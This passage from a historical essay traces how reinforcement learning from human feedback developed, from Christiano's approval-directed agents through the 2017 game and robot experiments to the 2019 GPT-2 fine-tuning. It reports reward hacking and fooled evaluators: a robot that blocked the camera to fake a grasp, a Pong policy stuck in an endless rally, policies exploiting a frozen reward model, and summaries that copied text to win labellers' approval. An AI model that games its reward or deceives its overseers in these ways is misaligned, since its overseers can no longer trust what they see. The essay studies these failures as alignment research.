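Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag went on to test their approach on a small physical robot in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, and their *Interactive Robot Education* dealt with judges who make mistakes or lose interest. Knox and Stone, with Adam Setapen, nearly used the field's later name in the title of *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. But the tasks were still ones that conventional programs could already do, usually better in the long run. RL itself was also limited, so there were few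 harder tasks to which anyone could have applied human feedback until 2013, when DeepMind showed that a deep neural network could learn to play video games from the images on the screen.

### From inferring values to seeking approval

Christiano came to human feedback because of the same worries about AI risk that had motivated value learning. From 2014 to 2016 he published a series of posts on "AI control", his term for getting AI systems to do what their users want. Researchers now call this alignment, and more often use "AI control" to mean limiting the damage a misaligned system could do.

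In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano questioned the assumption that an advanced AI must have goals of its own, which its designers then have to get right. He described an AI called Arthur that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh only has to rate the next step, whereas Dewey's value learner has to score entire futures, including ones that no human has ever imagined.

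Like TAMER, Arthur takes the action that it predicts a person would rate most highly, and relies on that person to think about the consequences. But TAMER predicted ratings that trainers gave by pressing a key within a few seconds, whereas Arthur predicts a judgement for which Hugh might have hours, assistants and powerful computers. Hugh does not have to spend that time on every decision, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what he would say.

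Christiano expected mistakes in this design to do less harm. A powerful system given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. But if the overseer of an approval-directed system is tired and rates actions carelessly, the system will do a careless job, and the overseer will probably notice. The system would also change course when its overseer's opinion changed, so its designers would not have to settle every question in advance.

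That argument is weaker if Arthur is good at finding actions that Hugh overrates. Christiano acknowledged that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that a system that maximises approval might find and take those actions. He proposed that Arthur's internal decisions, such as which calculation to do next, should also be ones that Hugh would approve of. Arthur would then have no reason to search for Hugh's mistakes, since Hugh would not approve of that search. But Christiano did not know whether anyone could build such a system without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it, and considered this probably the most important question to follow up.

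In a later post on Arbital, Christiano put approval-directed agents in a broader group he called "act-based". The group also included systems that imitate what a user would tell them to do, and "narrow" value learners that infer what the user would prefer them to do. All of these systems serve the user's short-term preferences, such as having a question answered properly, and do not need a complete theory of human values.

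### Training an evaluator

In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano considered how to train a system to answer questions. The usual method, as in supervised fine-tuning, was to train it to imitate answers written by people. He objected that this gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also pushes the system to answer like a person even where it could do better, or where it should admit that it does not know something a person would find obvious. And once the system is talking to users, its mistakes will lead to conversations unlike any in its training data.

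People could instead rate the answers the system gives. This deals with all three problems, but the ratings apply to one system at one stage of its training. As the system improves, it gives different answers, and people have to rate those too. A collection of written answers, by contrast, can train any number of systems.

Christiano's main suggestion for reducing the cost was to train a second model, an evaluator, to predict the ratings people would give. The evaluator, which is the reward model in RLHF, would then train the question-answering system, while people kept supplying some ratings for the evaluator to learn from. Christiano called the idea very straightforward, but suspected that making it work well would be hard and that researchers would learn something from trying. He also suggested asking people about the cases where their answers would be most informative, as Akrour and colleagues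 had done with robots, and making better use of unrated data.

### Comparisons, scores and circular preferences

The evaluator could learn to predict scores, or to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Approval directed agents* had used scores between 0 and 1, and one of its examples shows how much an agent's choice can depend on the way scores are assigned. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, while Hugh, who rates his actions, knows whether it is safe. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur will cross even though a collapse would be a disaster.

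Christiano suggested that Hugh should penalise unnecessary caution only slightly. Suppose he rates stopping at a safe bridge 0.995, and still rates a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0. Stopping is then worth 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, while crossing is worth 0.99, so Arthur stops. But if Hugh rates needless caution 0.98, stopping is worth about 0.98 and Arthur crosses. A change of 0.015 in one rating decides whether Arthur takes the risk, and few people could rate actions that precisely.

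In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano imagined giving such ratings himself and found it very hard. How good an action looks depends on what else the system could have done. To reward small improvements, a rater has to give different scores to nearly equal answers and stay consistent from day to day. Choosing between two answers side by side is easier. Comparisons should help most early in training, when nearly every answer is bad and would get about the same low score, but people can still say which is less bad. Comparisons also keep working as the system improves, whereas scores have to become stricter, the problem Knox and Stone had expected with TAMER's trainers.

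Comparisons can, however, contradict one another. Suppose a person judges three answers on accuracy, brevity and friendliness, and prefers whichever of two is better on at least two counts. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on friendliness. The person prefers A to B for accuracy and friendliness, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for brevity and friendliness. No set of scores can match these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

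Christiano's solution was to treat the comparison as a game between two players. Each proposes an answer, and the player whose answer the person prefers wins a point from the other. With these three answers, the game is the same as rock, paper, scissors. If one player proposes A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, the other can expect to win:

- *b* − *c* points by proposing A
- *c* − *a* points by proposing B
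- *a* − *b* points by proposing C

If *b* is greater than *c*, the other player can gain by always proposing A. To prevent any such gain, all three quantities must be zero, so *a*, *b* and *c* must each be one third. This is the game's equilibrium, and if training settles at all, the system will give each answer a third of the time.

Christiano thought this acceptable for most purposes, because no alternative reliably beats an answer that belongs to the equilibrium. For example, C beats A, but C loses to B, while A beats B. He was also willing to ignore how strongly the person prefers one answer to another, though this can change the result. Suppose C beats A by a full point, while A beats B and B beats C by only a third of a point each. If these margins count, the equilibrium is to give B three fifths of the time and A and C one fifth each.

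In the same post, Christiano proposed training a system on a model's predictions of people's comparisons, which is the core of RLHF, and he considered this the most important use of the idea. But the reward model in the 2017 work gives each sample a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle like this one, and its scores must contradict some of the person's choices.

### The cost of feedback and the limits of judgement

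Christiano saw the cost of human feedback as a safety problem. He argued in *Efficient feedback* that training methods with more human involvement tend to be better for control, but that if they cost too much, developers will choose methods with less. The cost also held up research by making many ideas about control too expensive to test.

Making feedback easier to collect would not help with judgements that people get wrong. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano gave the example of chess, where a system that relies on a person's approval will not make a brilliant move that the person mistakes for a blunder. An article by the Future of Life Institute about Christiano's work describes the same difficulty, in which a person might criticise a computer's move and only later realise that the computer was right.

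He hoped to deal with this by improving the overseer along with the system. Hugh could judge the small decisions that lead up to a move, such as which lines of play to examine, instead of the move itself. Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to judge, or help oversee a more powerful successor. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano called an approach scalable if AI systems reliably become more helpful as they become more capable. A method that works only while the overseer understands everything the system does would not be scalable.

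Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which introduced a wider audience of machine-learning researchers to the problem of how much time human feedback takes. Amodei and colleagues imagined judging their cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. Nobody has time to do this after every practice run, so the robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. Measures like these invite reward hacking. The robot should also throw away sweet wrappers but not a mobile phone that someone has dropped, and it cannot stop to ask about every object.

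The paper called this problem "scalable oversight" and turned it into a task researchers could work on. A system receives its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the researchers measure its performance on all of them. The system can ignore the attempts without a reward, which is slow, or it can fill in the missing rewards using a model trained to predict them from what happened in each attempt. It might also choose which attempts to have judged. If a person supplies the true reward, this is the arrangement in *Efficient feedback*.

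### What the safety work added

By the time Christiano proposed his evaluator, researchers outside AI safety had already published most of its parts. TAMER learned to predict a person's feedback in 2008. The French and German groups built systems that learned from comparisons in 2011, and in 2012 APRIL selected which comparisons to request. Christiano himself expected work on feedback for AI control to be continuous with existing machine learning research. People therefore did not need to be concerned about AI risk to invent the method.

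That concern did change the method's purpose. TAMER was meant to save practice time and make teaching easier, and Knox and Stone hoped to combine it with a coded reward where one existed. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train robots with as few rankings as possible. Christiano wanted human judgement to remain the source of the reward even for systems more capable than their overseers, so feedback had to work with the most powerful learning methods available and on open-ended tasks such as answering questions. He therefore had reason to scale the method up even if it did not beat a hand-written reward at Tetris. The concern also led to the plan to have AI systems help their own overseers, which had no counterpart in the work on games and robots.

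Christiano's posts contained arguments and proposals but no experiments. Nobody had yet shown that an evaluator trained on real people's comparisons could guide a deep neural network, or that people could supply enough comparisons to train the evaluator.

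## The 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots

In June 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the first evidence that real people's comparisons could train a deep neural network at an affordable cost. They included Christiano and his manager, Dario Amodei, who said in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) that the two of them were OpenAI's whole safety team at the time. The six researchers' method is the narrow form of RLHF, and most of its parts reappear in later work on language models.

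### Three processes running at once

Earlier programs that learned from comparisons stopped to wait for each verdict. Deep RL needs far more practice than a person can sit through, so Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. **Practice.** The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. The reward at each step comes from the reward model.
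2. **Comparison.** The program cuts clips of one to two seconds from this practice and sends them in pairs to a person. The person picks the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the pairs marked "can't tell".
3. **Fitting.** The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then practises against the updated version.

People judge whole clips, but the reward model has to score single steps. In the video games, a clip contained 25 steps, and the reward model scored each one from the last four screen images. A single judgement doesn't show which of the 25 steps made the clip better, but over thousands of judgements, the steps that often appear in preferred clips get higher scores. Identifying the steps that matter is harder when people judge whole demonstrations, which Akrour and colleagues had used.

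Short clips also save time. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

### Turning choices into rewards

To train the reward model, the researchers needed a formula linking its scores to the choices people make. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

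P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ is the sum of the reward model's scores for every step of the first clip, and R₂ is the same sum for the second. exp(R) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power R. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the first clip's scores add up to 2 and the second's to 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73 percent. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73 percent. Because the comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the scale, the researchers shifted and rescaled the scores to a standard range before using them as rewards.

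People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is much better, but the formula also implies that they almost never do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71 percent.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

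loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are one half. If the predicted probability of choosing the first clip is 71 percent, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34, when the person chooses that clip, and −ln 0.29, or about 1.24, when they choose the second. A choice that was predicted to be unlikely therefore changes the scores more than a likely one.

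The 10 percent allowance limits that pull. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is about 10 without the allowance and about 3 with it. A single mistake is then much less likely to undo what the reward model has learned from many careful comparisons.

### Choosing which clips to show

The researchers trained three reward models at once, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their scores as the reward. The differences between the models' predictions also gave a rough measure of uncertainty, so the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. For example, a pair was worth showing if the models predicted a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance that a person would prefer the left clip. If all three predicted 80 percent, the person's answer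 would probably improve the models less.

Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. It ignores whether the answer would change the policy, which the formula in APRIL was meant to account for. In some of their tests, choosing pairs at random worked better.

People made comparisons most often at the start. In the video games, the first 500 comparisons were of behaviour from an untrained policy, so the reward model had data to learn from before the policy began training. The rate then fell as training continued, and when the policy had trained for twice as long, people were answering about half as many questions per step. The reward model for the games used only the latest 3,000 comparisons, because older ones showed behaviour that the policy no longer produced.

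### Familiar tasks with the score hidden

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a written reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure how well it did. Eight were simulated robot tasks, such as running or balancing a pole, and seven were games for the Atari, a 1970s console. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen. They also hid the moment when a game ended or a robot fell over, because a policy can learn a lot about its task from what ends an attempt.

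Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons. Their instructions, which Christiano and colleagues reproduce, told them what counted as good. For a simulated robot called Ant, the first priority was standing upright, and the next was moving quickly to the right. For the Atari games, the contractors had to play the game for five minutes before judging a policy's play. So the contractors were applying a goal that the researchers had written in English. These experiments tested whether comparisons could teach a policy a known goal, which is easier than finding out what people want.

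For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with ordinary RL on the true reward, and with a version of their method in which a program compared the clips instead of a person. The program always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so its answers contained no human error.

On the robot tasks, the method did nearly as well as ordinary RL with 700 comparisons. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the method did slightly better than RL with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

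On the Ant task, people's comparisons worked much better than the program's, apparently because people were told to favor clips in which the robot stood upright. The written reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it helped less.

The Atari games were harder, and the human runs used 5,500 comparisons each. When the program made the comparisons, the method matched or came close to ordinary RL on Pong, a simple tennis game, and on the shooting game BeamRider. It approached that level more slowly on two other games. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a good deal but never reached that level. The program usually got about the same results as humans with 40 percent fewer comparisons. The researchers attributed this to human mistakes, to differences between contractors working on the same run, and to contractors working in bursts, which left some stages of training with too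 few judgements.

Training on human feedback worked better than training on the written reward in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so it earns almost no points to learn from. The contractors gave it credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting policy beat the one that the researchers' usual RL algorithm learned from the written reward. But it only equalled DQN, an older DeepMind algorithm, so human feedback had made up for a weakness in that particular algorithm.

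Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, and the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. With the program's comparisons, the policy eventually did nearly as well as ordinary RL, so the method could work on this game. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of Qbert might be confusing to watch.

Each of these human results comes from a single run, whereas the others are averages of three or five. The difference matters because deep RL gives erratic results. Rahtz (2018), who repeated the work as a side project, reported in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that one of his simplest tests succeeded only one time in three when he reran it with settings he had thought were fine. The experiments cover enough tasks to show convincingly that a few thousand human comparisons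 can replace the score in many games, but how people compare with the program on any one game is much less certain.

The method needed little human feedback. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, so a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and people saw at most 275,000 of them (5,500 pairs of 25-step clips), or about 0.55 percent of what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing for the same run about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little, but DeepMind said in its announcement of the work that the number would have to come down before the method could be used on real problems.

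### Backflips and other new goals

The method was meant for tasks that have no written reward. The researchers tried three such tasks, making the comparisons themselves. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background disrupted this.

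The backflip became the best-known example of the work. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot built up about 70 hours of simulated practice during that hour of human judgement. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, a co-author from DeepMind, pointed out that ranking clips of backflips is much easier than doing one.

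It is a weaker example of a goal that nobody can write down. The paper describes it as unclear how anyone would engineer a reward for such behaviour by hand, but OpenAI published one alongside its announcement:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Writing a reward function by hand took two hours, and the simulated robot trained on it did backflips, though much less elegantly than the one trained on human feedback. Human feedback was faster and gave a better-looking result, but on a task for which an engineer could also write a reward function. None of the game or robot experiments tested a goal like "be helpful", for which nobody has a formula.

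### What happened when the comparisons stopped early

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. They used the program's comparisons for these tests rather than people's, so the results don't show the effects of human error.

The most important test collected all the comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

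*Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), explained how this happens. The policy keeps changing after the comparisons stop, so it reaches situations that no one has judged. The reward model still scores them, sometimes much too highly, and training then pushes the policy towards the overrated ones. If comparisons kept arriving throughout training, a person would see the endless rally next to a clip of a point being won, and the reward model would learn to score the rally lower.

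Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at detecting when a case is beyond what they have learned, and give confident answers anyway. He thought a separate check for unfamiliar behaviour might help, but the team had not tried it. They also did not know how much feedback was enough, or how a system could determine when to request more.

An hour of comparisons was enough to teach a backflip because the comparisons were spread over the whole of training. A developer who collects the same number in advance, then trains a policy for a long time against a fixed reward model, is using the method that failed at Pong.

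Two other tests supported the researchers' decision to use comparisons of short clips. On the robot tasks, single frames gave much worse results than clips for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips each provided more information, but less per frame. With clips shorter than a second or two, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Comparisons also worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The scores in this test came from a program and were perfectly consistent, so it did not test the main reason for using comparisons, which was that people's scores are inconsistent.

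### The robot that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's announcement described a failure that is harder to fix with more feedback. A simulated robot was supposed to pick up an object, and people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Some of the robot's early attempts would have looked more like a grasp than others, people preferred those, and training made them more common, so this could happen without the robot having any notion of deceiving anyone. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake, because the reward model correctly predicted what people preferred. In Pong, the reward model's predictions were wrong, and asking people again would have corrected them.

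OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. The fix depended on somebody noticing that the grasp was fake and knowing what the evaluators were missing, which was easy with one robot hand in a simulator. Christiano had raised the problem of evaluators being fooled in his posts about approval, and it had now happened in an experiment. OpenAI acknowledged that the method was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

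### Why the researchers did it

The paper first gives an engineering reason for the work, which is to extend deep RL to goals that are hard to specify. Its second paragraph raises the concern about misaligned AI, for which it also cites Amodei's own earlier paper. Christiano and colleagues return to both reasons at the end, where they look forward to practical uses of deep RL and then to powerful systems serving "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

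The laboratories emphasised safety in their announcements, which they published a day apart. OpenAI began by calling the removal of hand-written goals a step towards safe AI, and closed by inviting readers to join its safety team. Leike and colleagues began with the benefits of AI and the need to develop it responsibly, and stressed more than OpenAI did that people without technical training could use the method. Both warned that a slightly wrong goal could lead to dangerous behaviour.

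OpenAI and DeepMind differed more in how they described the results. OpenAI described strong and sometimes superhuman performance. DeepMind also claimed superhuman results on Enduro, but said the system had "failed to work at all" on games such as Qbert and Breakout. DeepMind's description is harsher than the paper, which reports real progress on Breakout when the program made the comparisons.

In October, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, and Amodei presented the method to a general audience in a newspaper article, *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (2017). They proposed training with regular human feedback as a way to create AI that does not threaten humanity. OpenAI released its code with *Gathering human feedback*, which again described the method as a step towards safe AI and added that it would suit any RL problem with a reward that is hard to specify.

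What the researchers told interviewers is better evidence than announcements, which are written to make a good impression. Amodei told Wiblin that many of his colleagues at OpenAI cared about safety but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He and Christiano wanted to show them that it was possible. Some colleagues were persuaded, but others replied that the work was just machine learning, and Amodei accepted that they might be right. He did not think his work slowed AI down, and guessed that it might speed it up a little.

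Amodei intended the overlap with ordinary research. Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, reports his view that safety research should be worth doing even for someone with no interest in long-term risks, because practical results show whether it is working. Researchers had put most of their effort into making systems predict and act, and little into giving them complicated goals. Amodei thought it would be dangerous if this was still true when somebody built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of task. Leike likewise told Wiblin and Harris that the method was useful for new problems in the short term, and that in the long term it was a small step towards deciding what goal such a system should have.

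Kaufman asked why anyone needed to do this work for altruistic reasons when companies also want systems that do as they are told. Amodei replied that the work is more beneficial in the long run than in the short run, so companies will invest too little in it. He added that there were more promising ideas than researchers, so what got done depended heavily on what individual researchers found interesting.

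If he was right, the team's interest in safety brought the work forward, but the paper gives some reason to doubt that it did so by much. Christiano and colleagues describe their work as part of a recent trend, and cite papers from 2016 that had already combined deep networks with inverse reinforcement learning and with imitation. Other researchers were still training agents on human feedback in 2017, though on simpler tasks. Somebody would probably have joined the two lines of work before long. But joining them took skill. Even with the paper to follow, Rahtz needed eight months of spare time and about $850 of computing, and he spent most of the effort finding faults that left no obvious trace. Using his published code, also called *Learning from human preferences*, agents learned to play Pong from a program's comparisons and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from a person's.

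Christiano gave a more specific reason in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in the problems that worried him, such as what to do when people cannot judge the results. He wanted to remove this objection so that he and others could work on those problems. He wrote this in 2023 while defending RLHF against its critics, but it fits his earlier posts and what Amodei told interviewers in 2017.

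At first, he considered using only simulated feedback, with a program making every comparison. This would have been simpler, and enough to show that the method needed a manageable number of comparisons, but Amodei persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. Simulated feedback alone would not have shown the contractors' trouble with Qbert or their success with Enduro. To teach the backflip, the program would also have needed a hand-written reward, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

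## Moving to language models, 2017 to 2020

After the experiments with games and robots, Christiano wanted to try the same method on text. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI. The prototype used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network than the transformers used in GPT-2 and its successors. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it did not look promising enough to scale up.

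Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, and a first system in which AI helped people judge other AI by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to work. He wanted to begin with RLHF and then try debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it completed its first RLHF project in 2019.

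### More games, and a reward model that stopped learning

While that team was building its software, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, worked on two weaknesses of the 2017 method. People can only compare things the policy has done, so if it never reaches the important parts of a game, their choices cannot guide it there. The researchers also estimated that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. They therefore had the policy first learn to imitate recordings of an expert playing the game, and then train against a reward model as before.

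They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons each. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven games, and the trained agents played Pong and Enduro better than people. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must explore a long way before scoring, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

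A program made most of the comparisons, and contractors did clearly worse than the program on three games. Ibarz and colleagues found that the contractors favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The contractors meant this as encouragement, but it made the reward model overrate certain places, and the policy got stuck there repeating useless moves.

The researchers also took the fully trained reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. In three of the games, the new policy did much worse. It found behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scored highly, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting failures of this kind only when the comparisons had stopped. The 2017 researchers had seen the same thing in Pong.

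### Reward modelling as a research plan

In the same month, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* how the method might become a general way of making AI systems do what their users intend. They used "reward modelling" to mean the approach of the 2017 paper, extended to any kind of user feedback. Reward modelling separates what a system should achieve from how it achieves it, so developers can test the reward model on its own and replace the policy with a more capable one without starting again.

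The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that a neural network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compared this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take a computer an enormous amount of time, although anyone can check a proposed route quickly. They accepted that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since a person who cannot answer such a question cannot tell whether "yes" is right. It may hold again if the system also has to give an explanation that the person can check.

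Leike and colleagues listed five obstacles:

- People may not be able to supply enough feedback.
- The reward model may be wrong about behaviour unlike anything it has seen.
- The policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes.
- Some outcomes, such as a robot injuring someone, are too costly to happen even once during training.
- The policy may fail to learn what a correct reward model rewards.

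They described the exploitation of mistakes as possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot judge. Systems trained on easier tasks would help people judge harder ones. For example, people could not read thousands of drafts from a system learning to write fantasy novels, but one assistant could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar, and a third could follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, so people could train the assistants by ordinary reward modelling, then use the assistants' reports to judge the novels. Leike and colleagues did not know whether an assistant's small errors would lead to larger ones in the next system, and warned that success was not guaranteed.

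This plan gave safety researchers a reason to work on language, since assistants that summarise and criticise have to write. It also gave them a reason to care about performance. From the start, Leike and colleagues intended safety methods to be commercially competitive. They wanted aligned systems to cost no more and work no worse than others, because otherwise developers would be tempted to build unaligned ones.

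### Teaching GPT-2 what people like

Irving's team published its first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team used a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In two tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often add a summary to their own posts, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which gave the researchers human summaries for comparison.

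For each passage, the model wrote four versions and a paid worker, or labeller, chose the best. Reading the passage takes time, so it is efficient to get a choice among four versions out of each reading. The reward model gives each complete version a score *r*, and the predicted chance that the labeller picks version *b* is:

P(*b* chosen) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

If one version scores 1 and the other three score 0, the chance of choosing the first is 2.72 ÷ 5.72, or about 48 percent. With only two versions, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model used in 2017.

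The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced a score. The copy had already learned most of what it needed about English, so the comparisons only had to train it to predict which texts people preferred. This is probably why the fiction tasks needed so few comparisons. When the language model was trained with 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave about the same result.

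Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score highly on an automatic classifier that had learned to recognise positive product reviews on Amazon. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77 percent of cases. Cheerful fiction evidently differs from a favourable product review, and training on human choices captured that difference better than using the classifier, the closest program available.

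### The KL penalty

A language model can produce far more strange texts than good ones, and a reward model may give some of them high scores. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on the automatic classifier's score with no other restraint, its continuations broke down into phrases such as "easily easily easily". To prevent this, they charged the model for moving away from the one it had started as. The reward for answering a prompt *x* with a text *y* became:

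R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained produces y, and ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would produce it. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here the divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)) over the texts the model being trained writes.

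Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a text eight times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so the text's reward falls by 0.1 × 2.08, or about 0.21. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model so that its scores on the starting model's texts had a standard deviation of 1, which makes this penalty about a fifth of a standard deviation. Making a text more likely is worthwhile only if its score is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

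The researchers could also work out which policy would be best under this rule:

π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.1, if one text scores 0.21 higher than another, its odds against the other grow about eightfold. With β at 0.03, the value they used for Reddit summaries, the same difference multiplies the odds by about a thousand. But a text that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability, however high its score.

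The penalty kept the model's writing varied and close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. In the fiction tasks it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty was there to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues took the idea for the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 when applying RL to generators of melodies and molecules. The rewards for the melodies were based on music theory. Jaques and colleagues used the penalty again in 2019 for dialogue. The penalty, which became a standard part of later RLHF systems, therefore came from outside the safety teams.

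### Summaries that copied

For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices on each dataset. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 84 percent on the news articles. The researchers found these numbers worrying because the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on the news articles.

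The model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post began with a greeting or a similar opening such as "hello" or "so". Yet labellers slightly preferred the much simpler method of copying the first three sentences of any text.

One explanation is that copied sentences are usually true. The instructions told labellers to reject false statements and repetition, but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 cases on Reddit and 29 on the news. Those from a model fine-tuned on human summaries were accurate in only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. RLHF had therefore made the summaries more truthful by teaching the model to copy, which nobody had planned.

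The researchers also suspected that some labellers were working faster by checking for copied text as a test of accuracy. In a check on the Reddit and cheerful-fiction tasks, two researchers chose the same option out of four about 60 percent of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only around 40 percent of the time. Chance would give 25 percent. The reward model had learned to predict the labellers' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object had exposed the same weakness, though the cause there was a misleading camera angle and here it was hurried judgement.

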